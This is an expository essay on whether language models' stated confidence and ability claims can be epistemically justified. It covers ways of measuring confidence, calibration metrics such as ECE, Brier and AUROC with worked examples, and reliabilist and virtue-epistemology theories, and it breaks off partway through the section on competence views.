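# Whether AI systems' reports of their own confidence and abilities can be justified

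## What a model reports, and what it is for a report to be justified

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, and some of that text is about the model itself. A model may report that it is 90% sure of an answer, or that it can or cannot do a task. People rely on such reports when they decide how closely to check a result and whether to let an automated system continue unsupervised. One question is how often these reports are correct. Another, from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification, is what would make a report well grounded, so that when it is correct it is more than fluent or lucky.

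Suppose a developer asks a model working as a coding agent to fix a bug that makes one test in a software project fail. The developer describes the bug and asks how likely the model is to fix it. Before opening any files, the model writes "90% sure". It then reads the code, edits two files and submits a patch, and the developer runs their own tests to check whether the patch works.

### Before the attempt, after it, and in general

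In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) use the term in-advance confidence for a model's estimate of its chance of success before it attempts a task. After-the-fact confidence is its estimate once it has an answer. They collected both on a set of 500 software repair tasks. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test), and the researchers asked for its probability of success after every call and again after it submitted its answer.

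When a model says it is "90% sure" before attempting a patch, its report is about a patch that does not exist yet, and it has only the task description and whatever it learned in training about how such attempts tend to go. After the attempt, the same words are about a particular patch, which the model can reread. Many current models write out hidden working before they reply, however, and on a short task they can solve the whole problem there. An estimate that looks like a forecast is then a judgement of finished work. Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their single-step programming tasks by setting the allowance for hidden working to zero.

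"I can fix bugs of this kind" is an ability claim. It includes no success rate and covers an open-ended range of attempts, so a single attempt can neither establish nor refute it. It is also hard to say what "can" means for a learned system.

### Asking, sampling and reading token probabilities

Researchers can gauge a model's confidence in ways other than asking for it. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual measurements into three groups and illustrate them with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

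- **Asking.** The researcher asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If it writes "75%", the researcher records a confidence of 75%.
- **Sampling.** The researcher asks who directed the film 100 times and counts. If 95 answers name Fincher, confidence is about 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, confidence in Fincher is only about 40%.
- **Token probability.** The researcher gives the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club", asks "True or False?", and reads off the probability of the token "True" before any lottery takes place.

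Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the first of these explicit and treat the other two as implicit. They compare implicit measures to animal studies in which researchers use how long a rat will wait for a food reward in place of a report of how sure it is. Sampling also resembles one theory of human confidence, in which people feel more certain the more their candidate answers agree.

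The methods can give different figures, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found large gaps between them. They put 1,500 short factual questions to a mid-sized Qwen model and drew sixteen responses to each. Stated confidence and token probability clustered at the extremes, mostly near certainty, while agreement between samples ranged over the whole scale. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, sampling agreement scored the correct one higher about 83% of the time, compared with 56% and 60% for the other two methods and 50% for chance. The model's stated confidence in all the different answers to one question should also sum to 1, but on average the sum was off by about 5, which can happen only if the model is nearly certain of several incompatible answers. Sampling passes that test automatically, since shares of a total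 always sum to 1.

### Justification, truth and knowledge

The outcome of the repair does not by itself show whether the model's report of 90% confidence was justified. If the repair works, the model may still have written "90%" only because confident openings were common in the text it learned from, and it may write the same in front of every job, easy or hopeless. If the repair fails, the report may still have been justified, since anyone who is right to be 90% sure will be wrong about one time in ten. Outcomes do count over many reports, and calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and the share of cases that turn out right. Justification is whatever separates a well-founded report from one that merely turned out right. Long's *Epistemic Justification* traces the topic to Socrates' question in Plato's *Meno* about what must be added to a true belief to get knowledge.

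Justification does not fully answer Socrates, because a justified belief can be false, and even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example. John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden from his view, so his belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. Asking whether the coding model's report is justified is therefore asking for less than knowledge, and it avoids the larger question of whether models know anything, on which researchers disagree. Fierro and colleagues surveyed about a hundred researchers and found that 54% of the philosophers denied that the language models of the day knew anything, while 11% affirmed it. Among the computer scientists, 31% denied it and 34% affirmed it.

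Having a justification is also different from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes someone whose evidence supports the belief that house prices will rise, though she has never thought the matter through. She has a justification for the belief, but if she comes to hold it, it must also rest on the right grounds to be justified. Philosophers call this requirement basing. Similarly, if the bug description makes it plain that the repair is a one-line change, the model has excellent grounds for "90%". But if the figure comes from the cheerful tone of the developer's message, the report does not rest on those grounds.

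Philosophers disagree about what can justify a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. Some of them take this to mean whatever the thinker can find out by reflection, and others take it to mean the thinker's whole mental life. On either version, two internally identical thinkers are justified in the same beliefs. Externalists deny this because they think facts outside the thinker's perspective can also matter, such as how reliably a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth.

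Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, or that anyone could. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. If reliability were enough for justification, his belief would be justified, but to many people it looks like a groundless hunch. Some externalists agree that it is unjustified and add an internal condition, while others maintain that it is justified. Another case, the new evil demon, compares an ordinary person with an internal duplicate whom a demon has deceived about everything. The duplicate's ways of forming beliefs are very unreliable in that environment, yet the two seem equally reasonable. As Vahid (2017) describes in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, externalism explains well why justified beliefs tend to be true, but it neglects the subject's own perspective.

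Two copies of the coding model have the same weights and receive the same prompt, and both write "90% sure" about a repair. One works on projects like those it trained on, where nine in ten such repairs succeed. The other works for a company where most of its patches fail because of the internal tools, and nothing in the prompt hints at this. An internalist has to say that both reports are justified or that neither is, while an externalist can say that only the first is.

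"Internal" here means accessible by reflection. Epistemologists therefore count the acidity of a person's blood as external, even though it is in the body. Likewise, a numerical pattern in a network is not internal just because it is in the network.

### The model's justification and the developer's

The discussion so far has been about whether the model's report is justified. Whether a developer who reads the report is justified in relying on it is a different question, because either the report or her reliance on it can be justified without the other.

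Suppose her log of several hundred earlier repairs shows that when this model writes "90%", it succeeds 60% of the time. The model's reports are badly inflated, but she can still use them by reading "90%" as 60%. Now suppose the model's figures are excellent, but she has never seen it work and has no information about it. Reductionists about testimony hold that she needs independent reasons to trust a source before she relies on it, so her trust is unjustified however good the report is. Anti-reductionists think a speaker's word can give some justification without such reasons.

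Philosophers who study testimony have discussed the first kind of gap in human speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discuss Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution from good textbooks without believing it. If her pupils learn biology from her, they gain knowledge that she lacks. One reply is that the biologists who wrote the textbooks had that knowledge, though several philosophers have offered cases in which even the first speaker in the chain of testimony lacks it.

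*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) draws a related distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Edward Craig, between an informant and a mere source. A thermometer is a mere source, and people check whether it is calibrated. With an informant, they also ask how honest and how well placed to know the speaker is, and they argue with the informant. The developer with her log treats the model as a mere source. That may be all she needs, but it leaves open whether the model's report has any justification of its own.

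### Do models have degrees of confidence at all?

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street make three claims about the credences that researchers attribute to models.

Keeling and Street first claim that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model. Researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and medicine, not only about word order, which counts against reading "the model is 75% confident" as shorthand for a fact about which token comes next. Keeling and Street use the researchers' declared aims to argue against a second reading, which treats the figure as a useful number elicited from the system, with no claim about any state behind it. Researchers want honest models, and they worry that a model might get good calibration scores by imitating a well-calibrated person, a worry that makes sense only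 if there is something for the model to be honest about.

Keeling and Street next argue that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside models' own reports as evidence, because a system trained to mimic human writing would produce talk of confidence whether or not it had any. They rely instead on inference to the best explanation. Models can navigate a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout, and perhaps the best explanation is that they have degrees of confidence about the layout. But a grasp of statistical patterns in language might also explain this. Researchers can also train a probe, a small second network, to predict better than chance from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model holds this information as a belief, let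 alone a graded one.

Keeling and Street's final claim is that even if models do have credences, the three measurements may fail to track them. When a model states a figure, random sampling comes between any inner state and the words, so another draw might have given a different number. This objection is weak on its own, because a noisy measurement can still be informative. Keeling and Street allow that the spread of many such reports might be informative, as it might be with a person whose answers fall in the right region each time.

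Sampling runs into a deeper difficulty, because the spread of answers depends partly on settings that the user chooses. The main one is temperature, T. A model gives each token k a raw score x_k, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T).

Suppose just two answers are in play, with scores of 2 and 0. At T = 1 the leading answer gets 88% of the probability, at T = 0.5 it gets 98%, and at T = 2 it gets 73%. The model is the same throughout. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and drawing from the full range of tokens, but they see no positive reason yet to think that even this spread mirrors confidence. Matta and colleagues write the missing link down as an explicit assumption, that the distribution of sampled answers equals the model's credence, and note that most work of this kind relies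 on it tacitly. (They themselves sampled at 0.5, which by Keeling and Street's standard exaggerates the agreement.)

They also compared questions such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" with the same question when the model already has Fincher's name. Anyone who gets the first question right must get the second right, so confidence in the second should be at least as high. On 31% of such pairs, agreement among sampled answers was lower for the second question. Either the model's credences are incoherent or sampling does not measure them, and the result cannot show which.

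Token probabilities belong to tokens, while credences concern propositions, so some rule has to connect them. The probability of "Yes" will not do, since "yes" and "absolutely" also affirm. Adding up all the affirmative tokens ignores the share that goes to irrelevant words. Keeling and Street then try a ratio:

credence = P(affirmative tokens) / [P(affirmative tokens) + P(negative tokens)].

This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express legitimate attitudes. Nobody has a principled way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes these probabilities.

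Newer evidence bears on both sceptical claims. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could account for many different things a model does. They used three settings: testing patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and for each case they gave the model sixteen prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single hidden degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. One stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that predictive power. The pattern was much weaker in less capable models.

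This supports asking models for their confidence, at least with strong models, since the number a model states is evidently related to what it goes on to choose. It does not settle whether the number reflects a credence. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. Keeling and Street had in mind mental states that cause behaviour, and a number can predict behaviour without reflecting such a state. A model's stated confidence can also be consistent with its choices and still be wrong, as when it says 90% and bets accordingly but should have said 50%.

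### If models have no beliefs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models lack. On that view, a model's "90% sure" can't be true or false, and the question of whether it is justified doesn't arise. A milder position accepts that the outputs have meaning but denies that models assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes how an enthusiast could reply by calling the output "quasi-assertion" and pointing out that passing on knowledge might require only a reliable causal link between a sentence and an earlier information state. For example, a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker tells passengers about their gate as well as a human employee's does.

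On the milder position, most of the question remains. Strictly speaking, only beliefs can be justified, so a model without beliefs has nothing to justify. But some process produced the "90%", and it did so well or badly. The figure may vary with the difficulty of the bug or stay at 90 whatever the bug is. It may be based on signals in the network that are relevant to success, or only on imitation of how confident programmers write. These differences matter to the developer whether or not the model has beliefs. Theories of justification that depend on a subject's perspective are the hardest to apply if there is no subject.

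There are four competing views of what it takes to produce a report well. According to process reliabilism, the "90%" is justified if the kind of process that produced it usually yields accurate reports. Competence views require the report to come from a stable disposition to judge such chances correctly, so that its accuracy is to the model's credit and not a matter of luck. On the testimony view, the model must be answerable for its report, giving reasons when someone challenges the figure and revising it when the reasons fail. On the inside-access view, a model is justified only if it draws on its own states in a way that no outside observer with the same public information could.

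## The view that a good record of accuracy is enough

According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, whether a coding model's report that it is "90% sure" is justified depends on how often the process behind the report gets such things right. How the report sounds and whether the model could defend it don't matter. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts reliabilism among the leading accounts of justification.

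### Goldman's argument from causes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain justification without using words that already presuppose it, such as "grounds" or "reason to believe". He first considered proposals that ignore how a belief came about, and he found a counterexample to each in which the belief has a bad cause. Under one proposal, a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. But suppose Nelson believes a complicated theorem because of confused reasoning. A theorem cannot be false, so his belief would count as justified under this proposal, though it plainly isn't.

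He then compared the causes of unjustified and justified beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation, which produce unjustified beliefs, often lead to error, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection, which produce justified ones, mostly lead to truth. Degrees of justification follow the same pattern. A hiker who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than one who glimpses it from far away, and beliefs formed from a good close look are wrong less often. Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes or sustains it.

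He defined a process as a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, as memory turns an earlier belief about Lincoln's birth into a present one. A single run is either right or wrong, so only a repeatable type of process can be right 80% of the time. Each run belongs to many types, and choosing among them is a serious problem for the theory. A language model fits his definition well because it turns a prompt into text, and a researcher can run it thousands of times and count how often it is right.

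The reliability requirement needs a qualification for reasoning, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman therefore requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. He adds that the premises must themselves be justified. If a developer describes a bug wrongly, a model may reason well from the description to a bad estimate.

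Under the theory, a person can have a justified belief without being able to say what justifies it. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence but has since forgotten the evidence can still be justified in believing it from memory. Goldman denies that thinkers must be able to tell whether their own beliefs are justified. On his view, a model may be justified in reporting 90% confidence even if it cannot explain that figure.

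Goldman made one concession to the thinker's perspective. In his example, Jones's parents, whom Jones has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are not genuine. Jones's memory is reliable, and he goes on believing it. Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified because Jones could have taken his parents' word into account, and doing so properly would have led him to give the beliefs up. On this view, justification depends partly on whether the thinker failed to use reliable processes that he could and should have used. Goldman admitted that it is vague which processes count as available.

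This concession does not help with Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, who has no evidence against his power. Kelp, in *How to Be a Reliabilist*, notes that Norman and the demon's victim are especially awkward together, because they suggest that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes several replies. Goldman later replied that people judge beliefs by consulting a mental list of processes they take to be reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the processes they consider unreliable, so Norman's belief strikes them as unjustified even after they are told that his power works. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints. Norman's power seems to have no such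 origin. A model's habit of stating confidence comes from learning, but treating the network's design as its innate constraints is only an analogy.

### From belief to degrees of confidence

Goldman's theory counts true beliefs, but "70% sure" is neither true nor false. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang considers several repairs, the simplest of which is to count how often the things a person is confident about turn out true. Suppose it rains in a city on 90% of days, and a forecaster who knows this puts the chance of rain at 51% every morning for a month. If it rains every day that month, she leaned towards the true answer every time, but her 51% was still far too low.

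Another repair requires confidence to match the objective chance of the event. Tang's counterexample is Jack, whose statements are known to be true 60% of the time. A listener with no other evidence should be 60% confident in what Jack says, even if each statement concerns a settled matter whose chance is already 1 or 0. The same goes for a model's answers to factual questions. The objective chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 1, but a model that gives this answer may still reasonably report 70% confidence in it.

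Dunn's *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* develops a proposal that avoids both problems. The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who suggested judging a habit of forming opinions by how closely the degree of belief it produces matches the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth. On this proposal, a process that produces 80% confidence is reliable if it is right about 80% of the time when it does so. If we add the assumption that reliably produced confidence is justified, we get a theory of justified confidence. Dunn defends only the account of reliability and leaves open whether justification requires more.

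Dunn argues against the natural alternative of measuring how close confidence comes to the truth, which gives the best marks to high confidence in truths. Suppose one birdwatcher sees a blue patch in a tree and becomes 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and 95% of such patches are blue jays. Another sees a red patch and becomes 70% confident that it is a cardinal. Some red patches are berries, and 70% are cardinals. Both watchers have responded correctly to the evidence. A third sees blue patches but is only 60% confident that each is a jay, although 95% of them are. This is plainly a worse response than the cardinal watcher's, yet the third watcher's average squared distance from the truth is 0.17, against 0.21 for the cardinal watcher, and lower is better. The third watcher scores better because jays are easier to identify. Similarly, a model with badly judged confidence can outscore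 one with perfectly judged confidence if its questions are easier.

Dunn counts cases that could easily have arisen as well as the actual record, because a good record can be due to luck. These cases keep the process the same but vary its surroundings. He imagines a professor who each day lies to every odd-numbered visitor and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane happens always to have been an even-numbered visitor, so the beliefs she got from the professor are all true, but asking this professor is not a reliable way to learn things. Similarly, a language model's good score on one set of test questions is evidence of reliability but is not the same as being reliable. How wide the range of cases should be is a separate dispute.

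### How to measure a record

Suppose a model gives N answers. Answer i comes with confidence c_i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(right | confidence = c) = c.

Real records rarely contain enough answers at exactly 83% to check this, so researchers group similar figures into bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

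ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right, and conf_m their average confidence. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used ten bins. A bin can hide errors that cancel out. If a model is always right when it says 81% and right only 70% of the time when it says 89%, and it says each equally often, the bin from 80 to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%. Its calibration error is zero, though both figures are wrong.

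The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)².

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a model correctly assigns its answers a 70% chance of being right. If the penalty were the plain difference, it would average 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve the model's score. With the squared penalty, the averages are 0.21 and 0.30. A measure like this is called strictly proper, meaning that a speaker gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she actually holds.

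The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence. Let c_j be the confidence in group j, n_j the number of answers, r_j the share that are right, and r the share right overall. Then

Brier = Σ_j (n_j / N)(c_j − r_j)² − Σ_j (n_j / N)(r_j − r)² + r(1 − r).

Statisticians call the first term reliability, the second resolution, and the third uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how much the model's success rate varies across its confidence levels, and a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right and is greatest when the model is right half the time. Dunn uses a two-part version, with calibration and what he calls refinement, which equals uncertainty minus resolution.

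AUROC ignores the levels of confidence and looks only at their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong).

It therefore measures discrimination. Random confidence figures would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

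Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives a confidence of 70% for every answer. Model B gives 95% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 45% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Model C sorts its answers exactly as Model B does, but gives 100% where B gives 95% and 99% where B gives 45%.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
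| Model A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.1525 | 0.79 |
| Model C | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.79 |

Model B is overconfident by five points in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.05. Its Brier score is 0.1525, which is reliability (0.0025) minus resolution (0.06) plus uncertainty (0.21). Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the two are tied in 708. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. For comparison, the older model GPT-3.5 scores 0.778 on multiple-choice questions in an example from Steyvers and Peters.

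Suppose the developer has time to check 40 of the 100 answers. With Model A she has to pick them at random, and she will find about 12 of the 30 errors. With Model B she can check the answers marked 45% and find 24. Model B's confidence reports are more useful to her here, even though Model A is better calibrated.

She can also correct Model B's stated confidence once she has enough of its record. Reading "95%" as 90% and "45%" as 40% removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.15. Reading Model A's "70%" as any other number would make it less accurate. A high AUROC is not enough either. A reader without Model C's record would take nearly every answer as certain, although 30 are wrong. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models and found that good calibration and high AUROC do not always go together in practice.

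### The speaker who only repeats a base rate

Model A is a problem for a theory that equates justified confidence with calibrated confidence. The theory implies that Model A's reports are perfectly justified and Model B's slightly less so, even though Model A reports the same confidence for an easy sum as for an unsolved problem. Goldman himself considered calibration as a measure of reliability for degrees of belief in 1986, but rejected it because someone who is right 70% of the time could then be perfectly reliable by assigning 0.7 to everything.

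Dunn replies that a constant confidence figure usually matches a model's accuracy by accident. If the next 100 questions are harder and Model A gets only 40 right, its stated confidence will still be 70%, and its calibration error will be 0.3. Dunn judges reliability partly by cases that could easily have arisen, so Model A is unreliable whenever the mix of questions could easily have been different. This is true in most practical situations, because people ask a model whatever they need to know.

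But sometimes the base rate is stable. In Dunn's own example, 70 of 100 patients with swollen fingers have a broken finger, and not by chance. One diagnostic process uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 70% chance of a break. Another also uses pain levels. It gives a 90% chance to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a break, and a 50% chance to the other 50, of whom 25 do. Both processes are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the one that uses pain levels.

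Dunn accepts that the two processes are equally reliable and says that the better one has a different virtue. He compares this to the difference between believing that a finger is broken and believing that it is broken or jammed. If each kind of belief is true 90% of the time, the two are equally reliable, but the first is more useful. A person who believed only things like "either there is a tiger here or there isn't" would be perfectly reliable but would learn nothing about tigers. Dunn suggests refinement as a measure of this other virtue.

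The comparison is not fully convincing. Someone who believes only trivialities avoids the question, but a speaker who repeats a base rate answers it while ignoring relevant evidence. Suppose a coding model fixes 70% of bugs, and a bug report mentions that the failing test needs a server the company has permanently shut down. If the model still reports a 70% chance of fixing this bug, its report is unjustified, even if its estimates are accurate on average.

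Tang draws this conclusion about a forecaster who says "20%" every day because it rains on 20% of days, without looking at the weather data. Her figure may be justified while the base rate is all she has. Once she has evidence pointing strongly to rain and ignores it, the justification is gone. On Tang's own theory, a confidence of x is justified only if two conditions hold:

1. It is based on some ground g, and claims held on that ground are true about x of the time.
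2. The thinker has no more inclusive ground g′ for which that rate is different.

A ground is a psychological state, such as an experience or a memory, that the thinker takes into account in forming the belief. To illustrate the second condition, Tang describes a person who is confident that there is an elephant in front of him because he seems to see one, but who also remembers taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. High confidence would be right if the visual experience were his only ground, but it isn't right given both grounds.

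This makes the theory require discrimination, but only as much as the evidence allows. A model that says "50%" for every toss of a fair coin has an AUROC of 0.5, but its confidence is justified because none of its evidence separates the tosses. Model A's "70%" is equally justified if none of its evidence distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. If Model A could distinguish the two groups that Model B distinguishes, the right figures were 90% and 40%, and "70%" was unjustified for both.

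Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), finds a flaw in Tang's second condition. A fair die has landed, and two people are each 50% confident that the number is even, because the die is fair. The first person also knows two separate facts, that the number is less than 4 and that it is greater than 1. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3. They have the same total information, and 50% is the correct confidence given that information. But the first person has an intermediate ground, "less than 4", on which the chance of an even number is only a third. As Pettigrew reads the condition, it counts the first person as unjustified and the second as justified, which makes no sense.

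He therefore replaces the condition with two separate assessments. A confidence can fit the ground on which the thinker bases it, and it can fit the thinker's total evidence. In his terms, the base-rate forecaster is "doxastically" justified, because "20%" fits the ground she uses, but not "propositionally" justified, because it does not fit everything she has. This solves the problem of the die. The cost is that her report keeps one kind of justification after she has ignored the weather data, so that kind is no longer something counterevidence can defeat. For a person deciding whether to rely on a model, the fit with total evidence is the more useful standard. (There are other open questions about Tang's theory. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects that it fails to explain degrees of justification properly, and Tang himself leaves open how to measure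 them.)

Pettigrew also asks why anyone should care about calibration. It is too easy to achieve. A speaker who gives 50% to every claim and 50% to its denial is perfectly calibrated whatever the facts are, while one who gives 99% to a truth and 1% to its denial is not. He thinks that what is valuable is accuracy, meaning high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods, and that confidence is justified when it has the best expected accuracy given its ground. On the Brier score, if claims with that ground are true with probability p, the expected penalty for saying x is

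p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when x equals p, so the justified confidence is again the one that matches the success rate. Pettigrew proves that the same holds for every continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. His theory, Dunn's account of reliability (when combined with a suitable way of picking out processes) and Tang's theory without its second condition all imply that the same confidence fits a given ground.

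Pettigrew's argument does add a reason to want discrimination. The term p(1 − p) is the penalty that remains even when x is exactly right, and it shrinks as p moves towards 0 or 1. A speaker who gives all the answers the same confidence has a remaining penalty of 0.21. One who separates the answers that are right 90% of the time from those that are right 40% of the time has a penalty of 0.09 on the first group and 0.24 on the second, or 0.15 on average. Anyone who wants accuracy therefore has a reason to use the finer evidence. The birdwatcher example is not an objection to this use of the Brier score, because Pettigrew compares different degrees of confidence on the same ground and never compares jays with cardinals.

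### The model that imitates a calibrated person

A model might be well calibrated only because it copies what well-calibrated people wrote about how sure they were. Stephanie Lin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, in early work on training a model to express its confidence in words. A copied "80%" would reflect the person's chance of being right rather than the model's.

Much depends on what the model copies. If it copies a person's answers along with their confidence, it is right whenever the person is, so the confidence figures fit its answers as well as they fit the person's. In a human example from Tang, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and becomes 90% confident of it. If about 90% of what she accepts from this teacher about Darwin is true, her confidence may well be justified, although she has checked nothing herself. A reliabilist has no reason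 to treat a model worse than Ida for passing on an expert's answer with the right degree of confidence.

Now suppose the model works out its own answers and copies only a person's confidence. The person gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 50% of questions about minor historical figures right, and reports those percentages as their confidence. The model gets 60% of the arithmetic questions and 90% of the history questions right. If it copies the person's confidence on an equal number of each, its calibration error is 0.35. Its AUROC is 0.30, worse than chance, because it is more confident on arithmetic, where it is less accurate. Confidence copied in this way is already unjustified on the reliabilist's theory, and an ordinary test would detect the problem.

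The objection is hardest to answer when the model happens to be good and bad at the same things as the people it copies, so that its figures match its accuracy across the whole range of questions. Suppose its developers then train it further, and it still writes "80%" on questions where its accuracy has risen from 80% to 95%. This strongly suggests that the figure never depended on the model's accuracy. But Dunn varies the surroundings and keeps the process fixed, and a retrained model is arguably a different process. If so, the inaccurate reports after retraining don't count against the earlier ones.

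Dunn holds fixed only the patterns that are not accidental, so he could still ask whether the original match was an accident. It may not have been. The model learned from what people wrote, so the model and people may find the same questions hard because little has been written about them. In that case the copied figures are a dependable guide to the model's own chances. But if the match held only because training stopped on a particular day, it looks like Jane's luck with the professor. Dunn admits that the line between accidental and non-accidental patterns is vague, and the verdict here depends on where that line falls.

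Before an attempt, a person with no special information about herself may reasonably say "80%" because people like her succeed 80% of the time. This stops being reasonable when she ignores information she has about herself. The same test applies to the imitating model and to the speaker who repeats a base rate. If information available to the model shows that it can answer this question reliably, although most people could not, then the copied figure is unjustified under Tang's second condition.

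An accuracy record alone cannot show whether the model had such information. A low AUROC shows that the model's reports did not separate right answers from wrong ones well, but not whether the model could have done better. Even if the copied figures were calibrated and separated the two as well as the evidence allowed, a critic could object that the people who first wrote them, not the model, deserve the credit for their accuracy.

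## The view that the report must come from a competence

On competence views, a model deserves full credit for saying it is "90% sure" only if the report is right because of the model's own ability. Ernest Sosa developed the best-known version, which he first suggested in 1980, according to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*. His standard example is archery.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa evaluates any attempt at a goal in three ways. An archer's shot, for example, is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests her competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back. Her shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target thanks to the wind rather than her competence.

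Sosa treats a belief as an attempt at truth. Kelp (2017), in *Knowledge First Virtue Epistemology*, sets out the usual version of the theory, on which a belief is justified if it comes from exercising an ability to form true beliefs, and is knowledge if it is apt, meaning true because of that ability. In his example, Mr White reads 8:22 from a grandfather clock that has always kept good time. The time is 8:22, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is justified because he used his ability to read clocks, but it is true by coincidence and so is not knowledge. If the clock had stopped at another time, his belief would have been false but just as justified, since exercising an ability doesn't guarantee success.

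A competence is a stable disposition to succeed when one tries in suitable conditions. *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So* distinguishes this from merely being able to do something. A pool player who pockets all the striped balls with one shot was able to do it, but she has no such competence if she could hardly ever repeat it. The success rate that competence requires depends on the task. A baseball player can be competent at hitting fastballs while hitting well below half of them, but eyesight that misled its owner half the time would not be a competence. A person's actual record doesn't settle whether they are competent, because a competent person can have terrible luck.

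A competence is also general. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) contrasts "Jian can hit a home run" with "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". A coding model's report that it is 90% sure of fixing a particular bug is like the second claim because it is about a single case, but the competence behind the estimate has to cover many bugs.

### Seat, shape and situation

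Sosa divides a complete competence into seat, shape and situation. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso 2021) illustrates these with a driver. The seat is her basic skill, which she keeps even when asleep. The shape is her present condition, such as being sober and alert. The situation is her surroundings, including the road and the weather. A good driver who is slightly drunk in a hurricane still has the seat but lacks the complete competence.

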